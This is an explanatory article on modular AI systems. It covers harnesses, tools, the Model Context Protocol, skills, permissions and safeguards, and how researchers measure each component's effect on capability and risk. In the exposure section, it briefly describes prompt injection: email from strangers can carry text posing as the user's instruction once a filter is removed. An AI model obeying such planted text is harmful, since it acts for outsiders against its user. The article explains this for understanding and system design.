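# Modular AI systems: which component changes alter capability and risk

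## The parts of a deployed AI system and how a fixed model uses them

A modular AI system combines a trained AI model with separate parts that the system's operator can add, remove or replace. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The other parts include a program that prepares the model's input and acts on its output, connections to outside software such as search engines and calendars, stored notes, rules about which actions are allowed, and filters. Chatbots with web search, coding assistants and products sold as AI agents are all modular AI systems.

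Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The weights can then stay fixed for months while the rest of the system changes. In an afternoon, a company can connect its assistant to a payment service or remove an approval step, and the system may then do things the developer didn't test. Whether the test results still hold depends on which part changed and how the parts work together.

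Without connections to outside software, the model in an assistant built to read a person's email and book travel could suggest an itinerary and little more. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model lists the steps and the user carries them out by hand. The reason, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), is that a language model can only emit text, so some other process has to act on it.

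### Model, harness and the other parts

The program that runs the model is the harness (many papers call it the "scaffold"). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same split and divides the harness's work into six jobs: turning raw signals such as web pages into usable input, choosing what goes into the context (all the text the model receives at one step), running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking or limiting what happens. The survey treats memory and permissions as parts of the harness, but they are worth naming separately because an operator can change either one without rewriting the rest.

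| Part | What it is | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained network whose weights stay the same while other parts change | A language model from an AI developer |
| Harness | Software that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls, manages its context and decides when to stop | The program on the travel company's server |
| Tool | An outside program that the model can ask the harness to run | Flight search, mailbox search, "send email" |
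| Tool specification | Text that tells the model a tool's name, purpose and inputs | "Finds flights between two cities on a given date" |
| Plug-in | A packaged tool or connection, often one that a third party writes and updates | An airline's booking service |
| Skill | A file of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task | The employer's rules for expense claims |
| Memory | Text that the harness stores and later puts back into the context | "Prefers aisle seats" |
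| Permission | A setting that determines which tool calls may run and which need a person's approval | Search freely, ask before paying |
| Safeguard | A component that blocks, filters or asks approval for requests, outputs or actions | A filter that stops outgoing mail containing passport numbers |

Each of these is a component. One exact combination of components and settings, versions included, is a configuration.

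In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At start-up, the harness loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions into the context when a task matches the description, and any code in the folder may then run. A skill can therefore go unused throughout a round of tests and take effect later, when a request matches its description.

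A model can contain many parts, so a rule is needed to distinguish it from a system. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, bases the distinction on training. Parts that learn their weights together in a single training routine form one model. If something outside that routine transforms the data, the whole is a "compound AI system". Even a fixed template that rewords the user's question before the model receives it therefore counts as a second component. The rule can also be used to classify GPT-4, which some observers took for a single model and others for eight. GPT-4 is one model if the gate, the part that routes each input to one of several "expert" sub-networks, was trained together with the experts, but it is a compound system if a separate gate chooses among eight separately trained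 networks.

When the model's weights are fixed, the harness matters a great deal because it builds the model's context and acts on its output. Guo and colleagues write the context as C = A(c₁, …, cₙ), where A is the procedure that assembles the instructions, tool specifications, tool results, memories and the user's request. The output Y has the probability distribution P_θ(Y | C), where θ stands for the weights. If θ is constant, a new skill or tool specification can change Y only by changing C. A component's other effects come after the model has produced Y, when the harness runs the request in Y, refuses it, filters it, or calls the model again with a new context.

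### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June, returning on the 22nd, and to let the team know.

1. The harness assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions, the tool specifications, any relevant memory and the user's message. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, gives each specification a name, a description of when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. OpenAI's software inserts these into the model's instructions in a syntax that the model met in training. They take up room in the context, and the customer pays for them as input.
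2. The model produces a structured request in place of an answer. It contains the name of the flight-search tool and three arguments: New York, Barcelona, 15 June. (*Server concepts*, a documentation page about tool connections, uses almost exactly this example.) At this point nothing has happened outside the model.
3. The harness checks the request against the permissions. In Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, custom scripts run first, then rules that deny, then rules that require a question to the user, then the general permission mode, then rules that allow. If none of these resolves the matter, the request goes to a final function that the application's developer supplies, as Anthropic documents. A deny rule holds even in the mode that otherwise skips approval.
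4. If the request passes, the harness runs the flight search.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation, usually as text, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
6. The model produces either another request (block out 15 to 22 June in the calendar, then email the team) or a final answer, and the harness repeats steps 2 to 5 until a stopping rule applies.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that continues as long as the model's output ends with a tool request. It stops when the model gives a final answer, reaches a length limit, produces a preset stop marker or refuses. Anthropic also caps the number of rounds for tools that run on its servers, and a task that hits the cap comes back unfinished.

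Guo and colleagues stress that a proposed call is not yet an executed action. Permissions and many safeguards apply between the proposal and its execution, and a configuration can have strict checks at that point or almost none. The model receives only the tool's specification and the result, never the tool's code. If an operator replaced the program behind the flight search, the model's context would be identical until the first result came back.

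The design of a specification also determines how much the model controls. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for arguments that the application already has. For example, a refund tool can take no inputs if the harness knows the order number. Following this advice, the travel assistant's harness would fill in the traveller's name and payment card. The model could then choose a bad flight, but could not charge the flight to somebody else's card.

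### Connection standards

Each link between an assistant and an outside service used to need its own code, so connecting ten assistants to fifty services could take up to 500 connectors. With a common standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of sixty. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this reason in November 2024, announcing it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A service offers tools by running an MCP server, and the assistant contains an MCP client that connects to it. At launch, Anthropic supplied servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other products.

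The client first requests the server's list of tools. The Model Context Protocol specification defines each entry as having a name, a description and an input schema, with optional notes on how the tool behaves. The harness can place these entries in the context alongside the operator's own tools. An airline can therefore add "change my seat" to the travel assistant by adding one entry to its list. The model needs no retraining, and the assistant's operator may not have to write any code.

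That convenience gives the third party some control. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that a server offering change notices send them. It directs clients to treat notes on a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

The protocol's current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits and includes endorsements from Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The largest technical change is the end of standing sessions. Each request now carries all the information the server needs about the protocol version and the client. If a server must keep track of something, such as a seat on hold, it returns an identifier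 that the model has to copy into its next call, so a detail once kept in the connection now passes through the model's context.

### From early tool use to the agents of 2026

In 2021 and 2022 several laboratories built language models that could look things up, including WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot 2 and LaMDA 2. OpenAI cites all four as motivation for web browsing in ChatGPT, which it introduced with the first ChatGPT plug-ins in March 2023. Twelve outside organisations, including Expedia and KAYAK, supplied the first third-party plug-ins, so a user with early access could already put together a crude version of the travel assistant. Each third-party plug-in came with a small file containing one description for people and another for the model, so text written by third parties went straight into the model's context from the beginning.

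Shared standards followed, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and skills. Wikipedia's article *Model Context Protocol* lists press reports of OpenAI adopting the protocol in March 2025 and of Google's plan to do so that April. Skills started as an Anthropic feature in October 2025 and became an open standard in December, according to *Skills, on Their Own* (2026), a guide to writing skills.

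In June 2026, Guo and colleagues cited coding agents such as Devin, Claude Code and Codex, which diagnose and fix faults across entire codebases, and general-purpose agents such as Manus. They divided the development of such agents into four phases. Developers first worked on the wording of the prompt, then on what information to provide at each step, then on harnesses that check results and recover from errors. In the latest phase, they train the model itself to plan, use tools and recover from errors. The phases overlap, and all four kinds of work continue.

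### Capability, propensity, authority and exposure

Changing a component can alter four things. Capability is how well a configuration can perform a task at full effort. Propensity is what it tends to do, for example how often it refuses a harmful request. Authority is what the system's credentials and permissions let it read, change, spend or delete. Exposure is how much text or code from untrusted sources can reach the model. A new plug-in may well alter all four, but smaller changes to the travel assistant can alter some without the others.

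Suppose the assistant keeps getting arrival times wrong across time zones, and the operator adds a local calculator that takes two times and returns a number. The assistant now gets more itineraries right, so its capability has increased. The calculator doesn't give the assistant access to any accounts or bring in outside text, so the assistant's authority and exposure don't change.

Now the operator edits one line of the standing instructions so that the assistant offers the refundable fare first. The assistant could already find and book refundable fares, so the edit only increases its propensity to do so.

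The assistant's authority would expand if the IT department replaced its mailbox credential, which covers one employee, with one that covers the whole company. The harness would still pass along only that employee's mail, and the assistant would book trips just as well as before, but a mistaken "delete" could reach every mailbox in the company. Authority can also change during a task. A Claude Code user can add or remove a permission rule while the agent is working, and Anthropic notes that the change applies from the next tool call.

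Removing a mail filter can increase a system's exposure without increasing its authority. Suppose the harness passes along only messages from people in the address book, and the operator removes that filter. The credential already covered mail from strangers, so authority stays the same. But anyone with an email account can now put text in the model's context, including text that poses as an instruction from the user (prompt injection). The web browser that OpenAI built for ChatGPT in 2023 also combined high exposure with low authority, because OpenAI let it retrieve pages from the open web but not submit forms.

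Capability and authority overlap when a task requires a permission, since an assistant with no payment credential cannot buy a ticket however good its model is. An evaluator can keep them apart by testing capability with every permission the task requires, then checking separately what the deployed credentials allow. Propensity is harder to hold constant. In the calculator example, the new tool specification changed C, and any change in C can shift any output. The example only assumes that the assistant refuses the same requests as before, so the operator would have to measure whether it does.

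### Hard cases at the boundary

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and so produces a new model, even if the name, harness and tools stay the same. Yet its effect can be very similar to that of an ordinary component change. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning to customers whose many tool specifications take up too much of the context, because the retrained model can work with less of that text. For example, one travel company might keep a long tool list in its assistant's context, while another changes its model by training part of the list into the weights, and the two assistants might behave much alike.

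A longer thinking budget can change a system's capability as much as a new model can. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can allow more of these steps by changing a setting, without altering any weights. Schiestle and Imbrie report OpenAI's finding that o1 performed better when it had more time to reason. They also relay OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's illustration that raising the cost of answering a query from $0.01 to $0.15 might match, on that query, what a developer would get by raising training costs from $1 billion to $10 billion. They add that heavy use would eventually cancel the saving, which on Brown's figures would happen after roughly 64 billion queries ($9 billion divided by $0.14). For a single hard or dangerous task, the longer budget is far cheaper, so a useful description of a system's configuration has to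 include its thinking budget.

Some developers sell access to a model under a general name and later redirect that name to newer weights. The operator of the travel assistant is then running a different model without having changed anything. Because the weights determine whether the model is the same, a record of a configuration needs the exact version. A supplier can also change the software around fixed weights. When a customer uses Anthropic's hosted web search, for example, Anthropic runs the search loop on its own servers, and a single request may set off several searches before any response arrives. The customer is then buying access to a small system, and Anthropic maintains part of its harness.

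The hardest case is an ability that starts in a separate component and ends up in the weights. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation. Their first example is AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind announced in 2016. It combined a search through possible continuations with two networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It overtook AlphaGo after 72 hours of training, while AlphaGo had needed months. The merger does not explain all of the improvement, because AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely from games against itself, without human examples. The search remained a separate program, so only part of the system moved into the model.

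Reasoning also moved from a component into the model itself. Users first found that they could get better answers by prompting a model to work step by step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make this o1's default behaviour, so the prompt component was no longer needed. Safeguards can move into the model too. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed control vectors, which push a model's internal activity towards or away from a concept such as honesty while it runs. Control vectors complicate the rule that components reach a fixed model only through its context, because they act directly on its internals. Schiestle and Imbrie still count them as components because they are learned separately. The researchers later built on the idea with "circuit breakers", which use fine-tuning to interrupt harmful outputs inside the network. Circuit breakers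 are therefore part of the weights, unlike control vectors, which an operator can switch off.

A model may also need the right external component to use an ability in its weights. Anthropic publishes standard specifications for a few common tools, including a command line and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact specifications. Anthropic states that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better. An operator who replaces a standard specification with a custom equivalent can therefore lose some capability, even though the weights and the tool's function are unchanged.

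## How to measure the effect of one component

An operator who replaces a standard tool specification with a custom one will want to know how much capability the system loses. The simplest method is to run the same tasks with each version and subtract one score from the other. The difference depends on the model, the other components and, in a small test, luck. Researchers account for these factors in several ways, which can produce different estimates for the same component. The methods work for any score, including the share of harmful requests a system refuses.

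### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component and reruns the tests with everything else held fixed. If the travel assistant completes 70% of its test bookings with memory and 62% without it, memory adds eight percentage points. That difference no longer isolates the effect of memory if the prompt, the length limit or the number of retries also changes (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Even when nothing else changes, the result applies only to the configuration tested.

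Ablations can show that a harness succeeds for reasons its designers didn't expect. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Mingbird, a harness built around six checks that run before it accepts the model's claim to have finished. Switching off all six changed the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by +0.080, +0.117, +0.003 and −0.004 on four small models, and every confidence interval included zero. Removing a rule that blocks repeated tool calls lowered the mean score by 0.411 on the smallest model and left eight of 18 tasks with no output file. Mingbird had the highest mean score of the five harnesses in the study, and without the ablations a reader could easily have attributed this to the completion checks.

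A component can also look useless because the test never triggers it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found in *MedicalHarness* that commercial and open-source harnesses summarised old history in only 2–5% of runs at the models' normal context limits. For their ablations, they built a harness with a limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per request, so that summaries would be needed. Removing summaries lowered the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B on browser tasks from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs, but changed its score on clinical calculations by 0.01. The effect of a component also varied between models. Removing the planning tool left Qwen's browser score unchanged but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.18 to 0.

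Chance alone can produce differences as large as many reported effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of the same configuration on 15 customer-service tasks, with the model set to give its most repeatable output. The score was 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second, a difference of two tasks. A single ablation on those tasks therefore could not show whether a two-task difference came from the removed component or from chance.

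### Testing combinations

Ablations are especially misleading when components overlap. If a search engine and an encyclopedia can answer the same questions, removing just one doesn't change the assistant's performance, and an evaluator might conclude that the assistant needs neither. A factorial experiment avoids this mistake by testing every subset of the components. For example, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) compares all eight combinations of a translation model, compiler feedback and search in an agent that rewrites mathematics in the proof language Lean.

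These invented scores show what the extra tests reveal:

| Configuration | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 20 |
| Model with tool | 50 |
| Model with memory | 18 |
| Model with tool and memory | 44 |

An ablation of the full system puts memory's effect at −6 (44 minus 50). Adding memory to the bare model gives −2. Both figures are right for their own configuration. Likewise, the tool is worth 30 points alone and 26 beside memory. The difference is the interaction, which *Beneath the Surface* (2026) defines as

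I = (S_AB − S_0) − [(S_A − S_0) + (S_B − S_0)],

where S_0 is the score with neither component, S_A and S_B are the scores with one, and S_AB is the score with both. Here I = 24 − (30 − 2) = −4. If I were zero, the separate effects would simply add up.

Shapley values reduce all these comparisons to one number per component. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The evaluator imagines assembling the system in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when a component joins, and averages the changes. For n components and a score v(S) for each subset S, the value of component i is

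φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over every subset that lacks i. Two components can join in only two orders. The tool adds 30 if it joins first and 26 if it joins second, so its value is +28. Memory changes the score by −2 or −6, so its value is −4 (the match with the interaction is a coincidence). The values sum to 24, the whole difference between the bare and full systems, as Shapley values always do.

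Averaging discards information that an operator needs. Memory's effect is not −4 in either configuration, and the average gives weight to systems that nobody would deploy. The method also requires testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n components, which means 1,024 configurations for ten components. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the values of tools from a random sample of combinations.

Testing a planned fraction of the subsets also saves money. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes testing 16 of the 32 combinations of five extensions to a coding harness, including a permission gate and a to-do list. This would be enough to estimate each extension's average effect and every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible. Interactions need more data than simple effects. If each score has an independent error with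 standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.4σ for a simple effect, which is the difference between two scores, and 2σ for an interaction, which combines four.

### Every combination of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text in the prompt. The planning block, for instance, told the model to work out what information it still needed before acting. Most of the evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several articles, and its F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

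| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of absolute Shapley values on HotpotQA and about 55% on GSM8K. Planning had a negative value on both benchmarks, and its 95% interval on HotpotQA narrowly excluded zero (−0.055 to −0.003).

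The full set of components never clearly beat the best smaller set. In ten repeated runs on HotpotQA, the tool alone averaged 0.233 and the full set 0.177 (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, the tool with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of problems, and the full set solved 24%. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the best subset scored 0.441 on HotpotQA and the full set 0.372. This 19% lead was smaller than the 8B model's 32%, and it was not statistically significant in a single run (p = 0.13). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full set scored 0.398 and the tool alone 0.396, so the four extra components made almost no difference.

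Choosing the best subset after seeing the scores favours subsets that scored high by chance. The tool alone scored 0.284 in the original HotpotQA run, well above its ten-run average. To check for this bias, Liu left out the original run, and the tool alone still scored higher than the full set (p = 0.046). The single-run gaps on GSM8K and the 70B model have not been checked this way.

A component with a positive Shapley value can still lower a particular system's score, so the value alone doesn't justify adding it. Structured reasoning has a Shapley value of +0.028 on HotpotQA, but adding it to a system with only the tool lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. Its positive value came from other combinations, most of which scored lower than the tool alone.

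### Whether component effects add up

Liu's HotpotQA scores seem to support two opposite conclusions. An additive model, f(S) = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ, gives each component a fixed weight wᵢ and sets sᵢ to 1 when the component is present. It explains 91.6% of the variance among the 32 scores. Adding the ten pairwise interactions raises this only to 93.7% and makes the model worse at predicting configurations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But the paper also lists many sign flips, in which a component lowers the score when added to a small set but raises it when added to a larger one. If these flips are real, developers can't assess a component independently, because its effect depends on which others are present.

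Separating the tool from the other four components resolves most of the conflict. Subsets with the tool averaged 0.204 and subsets without it averaged 0.043, so the tool's presence explains about 86% of the variance. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about 39% of the remaining variance. The high R² therefore mostly reflects that the model needed the tool to answer, and it is weak evidence about whether planning has the same effect when combined with memory as with reflection.

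The evidence for sign flips is also weak. Liu compared what each component added to a smaller set with what it added to a larger set containing the smaller one. The larger set gained more in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%. If effects were perfectly additive, the two gains would be equal, and random error would put the larger set ahead about half the time. The 95% interval for the observed rate, 43% to 66%, includes 50%. Eighteen of the 20 largest discrepancies were sign flips, but none of the 20 was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

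In the paper's leading example, adding structured reasoning to the tool alone lowered the score, but adding it to planning, tool and reflection together raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Both scores come from a single run. Over ten runs, all four components together averaged 0.170, so much of that gain was probably luck. The reported synergy between structured reasoning and reflection, measured with the tool present, also shrank, from 0.126 in the original run to 0.045 on the ten-run averages.

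Liu also warns against adding components one at a time, arguing that this search would stop at the tool alone on GSM8K. The paper's own scores contradict this. The tool alone scored 22%, adding reflection raised this to 33%, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the highest score.

The experiment therefore leaves open how the four smaller components combine. Its other limits make it risky to generalise even the clearer results:

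- The tool block included the command for submitting an answer, so some of the tool's 70% share reflects the ability to answer in the expected form.
- Runs stopped after four steps, which gave planning and memory little chance to help.
- The benchmarks date from 2018 and 2021, and neither involves long tasks such as repairing software.
- Rewording the prompt blocks reshuffled the configurations, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions, although the tool alone beat the full set in all three.

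A control with meaningless padding was meant to rule out prompt length as the cause of the interference. The padded prompts scored about 0.03, close to the subsets without a tool. This shows that real components work better than filler, but it doesn't rule out that adding filler to the tool would also have lowered the score. The negative value for planning was measured by giving a small model a short written instruction, and may not hold for a planning program that stores and updates a task list.

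*Beneath the Surface* splits harness revisions into two parts and compares each part alone with the complete revision. In six of eight cases, the complete revision was more reliable than either part. One coding harness scored 69.9 before revision, 69.1 with one part, 68.0 with the other, and 72.6 with both. The differences are small, but an evaluator who tested only the separate parts would have rejected both.

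### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten on a general-knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common currency. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

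1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would give the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reviews five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, harness programs, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more training compute would be needed for the same improvement. The estimates rely on published results, which often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's CEG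 on those tests was above 20. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, despite having a translation tool.

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. A summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, describes some gains as worth 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1% of its cost. That percentage excludes the cost of running the system. For instance, having a second model choose among 100 candidate solutions made each answer about 200 times more expensive. Toolformer and several other examples involved fine-tuning, so they changed the weights as well as the components. Worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and agent harnesses required no training.

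A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can be large simply because extra training compute does little to raise the benchmark score. If the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a CEG of 10^(Δ/b). On HotpotQA, Davidson and colleagues estimated b at 15 points from two models. A harness called LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier one, which gives a CEG of about 400. If b were 10, the same 39 points would give nearly 8,000. For work that no bare model can do, such as running code or browsing the web, no amount of extra training compute would match the enhancement, so the CEG is undefined.

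Under this formula, the CEGs of two enhancements multiply only if their score gains add. For example, CEGs of 10 and 5 would then give a combined CEG of 50. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combinations would fall short of the product but had too little data to test this. On HotpotQA, Liu's full set scored below the tool alone on all three small models tested, but not on Llama-3.1-70B or Claude Haiku 4.5.

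In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of early reasoning models at around 10 on several mathematics and science tests. One of its comparisons holds the weights fixed by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. It attributes roughly half of the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training and half to the longer thinking. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Extended thinking also made outputs 10 to 20 times longer.

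Later research also cast doubt on using a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function of compute, f(C), because some improvements in training methods help more at larger scales. The gain from a component may also depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, but that the gains were smaller when they repeated their estimate with more recent models.

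### Splitting the variance between model and harness

To find out how far a harness's effect depends on the model, an evaluator can run every model under every harness. The score of model m under harness h is then

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε,

where μ is the overall mean, α_m is the model's effect, β_h is the harness's effect, γ_mh is their interaction and ε is variation between repeated runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding use this formula for their medical tasks. A smaller example with invented scores shows how it works:

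| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Mean | 45 | 57 | 51 |

The model means are each 1 point from the overall mean of 51, so the variance for the model is 1² = 1. The harness means are each 6 points from it, so the variance for the harness is 6² = 36. Without an interaction, model A would score 51 − 1 − 6 = 44 under harness 1. It scores 40, and the other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4 points, so the interaction variance is 4² = 16. The three variances add up to 53, the total variance of the four scores.

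Model B leads by 10 points under harness 1, but model A leads by 6 under harness 2. The ranking reverses because the interaction between model and harness is larger than the difference between the models. The harness effect of 36 raises both models' scores equally, so it cannot reverse the ranking.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that harness swaps routinely move scores more than published model advances do. It uses a related pair of measures. Harness variance is the variance across harnesses with the model held fixed. In the example, it is 100 for model A and 4 for model B, with a mean of 52. Model variance is the variance across models with the harness held fixed, and its mean is 17. Both means include the interaction of 16 (52 = 36 + 16 and 17 = 1 + 16), so the interaction needs to be reported separately.

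In their medical study, Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five models under five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. These shares depend on which models are included. On tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 for all five models but 1.45 for the three main ones. A wider range of models makes the harness look less important, even if the harnesses don't change. The shares also don't show which component is responsible, so the study needed ablations as well.

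A related question is whether a ranking of models would hold under harnesses that nobody has tested. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure this on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks from one benchmark, reliability can rise no higher than

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a),

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance of the model–harness interaction and n_a is the number of harnesses tested. If the invented variances of 1 and 16 held for models and harnesses in general, two harnesses would cap reliability at 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11, however many tasks the evaluator added. Reaching 0.8 would take 64 harnesses.

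Across nine public benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete model–harness systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between harnesses was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. An operator who will deploy one of the tested systems can largely rely on the system rankings for similar tasks. A developer whose customers will use the model in their own harnesses would learn more by testing more harnesses than by adding tasks.

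## How much changing the harness alters capability

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repairs, when it ran in a standard harness called SEAL, and 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code. The six leading models, all run in SEAL, differed by only 4.9 points, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which takes these figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph, concludes that the harness often matters more than the model. Other researchers who moved models between harnesses found that the cost changed a lot but the scores hardly changed.

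### The argument for the harness

The paper's claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis, covers long tasks that need many tool calls and some recovery from errors. It also applies only to models of similar ability. The argument has four steps:

1. A long task is a feedback loop. The result of each action becomes part of the task's state, s_t, from which the harness builds the model's next context, c(s_t).
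2. The harness controls the feedback. The model receives only c(s_t). It keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back, and it can react to an error only if the harness reports it.
3. Success over many steps depends on three properties of this feedback. A run is stable if the expected distance V from the goal never grows, or E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t). Context drift is the statistical divergence between the current context and the starting one. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and a correction reaching the model.
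4. Models of similar ability differ little from one another, so differences in feedback determine more of the score.

The first two steps of the argument describe how agents work and are hard to dispute. The third goes too far, because the paper treats stability, drift and lag as properties of the harness alone, although the model chooses the actions that change the state. If the harness provides a command line, the model can supply some of its own feedback by writing notes to a file, rereading the instructions and running the tests before it finishes. The loop therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the argument alone cannot establish which matters more.

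The fourth step is close to true by definition, because choosing models with nearly equal scores makes the variance between models small before any harness is tested. The paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that it judges similarity by leaderboard scores that themselves depend on harnesses. It also says the thesis would be refuted if an experiment on long tasks found more variance between comparable models than between harnesses.

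### Experiments with large effects

The paper's own experiment tested three models that ranked close together on a coding leaderboard, each in three harnesses. Each combination made two attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. The minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context, shortened the tool specifications and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

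| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. The experiment did not measure stability, drift or lag, so it supports the claim about scores but does not test the explanation.

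*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses, with predictions registered in advance. It used 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires searching, reading files and combining facts. One harness used ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another had the same model act as planner, actor and rater. The third had the model write a plan without tools, then carry it out in a fresh context. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap on those questions was 6 points.

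The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides a broader but less controlled comparison. It typically runs each model in a specialist harness for the benchmark and in a general one, where the model acts by writing Python code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models. Most specialist harnesses raised accuracy, and in the strongest cases switching harnesses gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The specialist harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others.

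Gundlach and colleagues also report that harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after controlling for price and benchmark. Their regression favours the harness in two ways. Most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects can fit that benchmark, while each model has a single estimated effect across all benchmarks. More capable models also tend to cost more, so the regression attributes part of the models' contribution to price.

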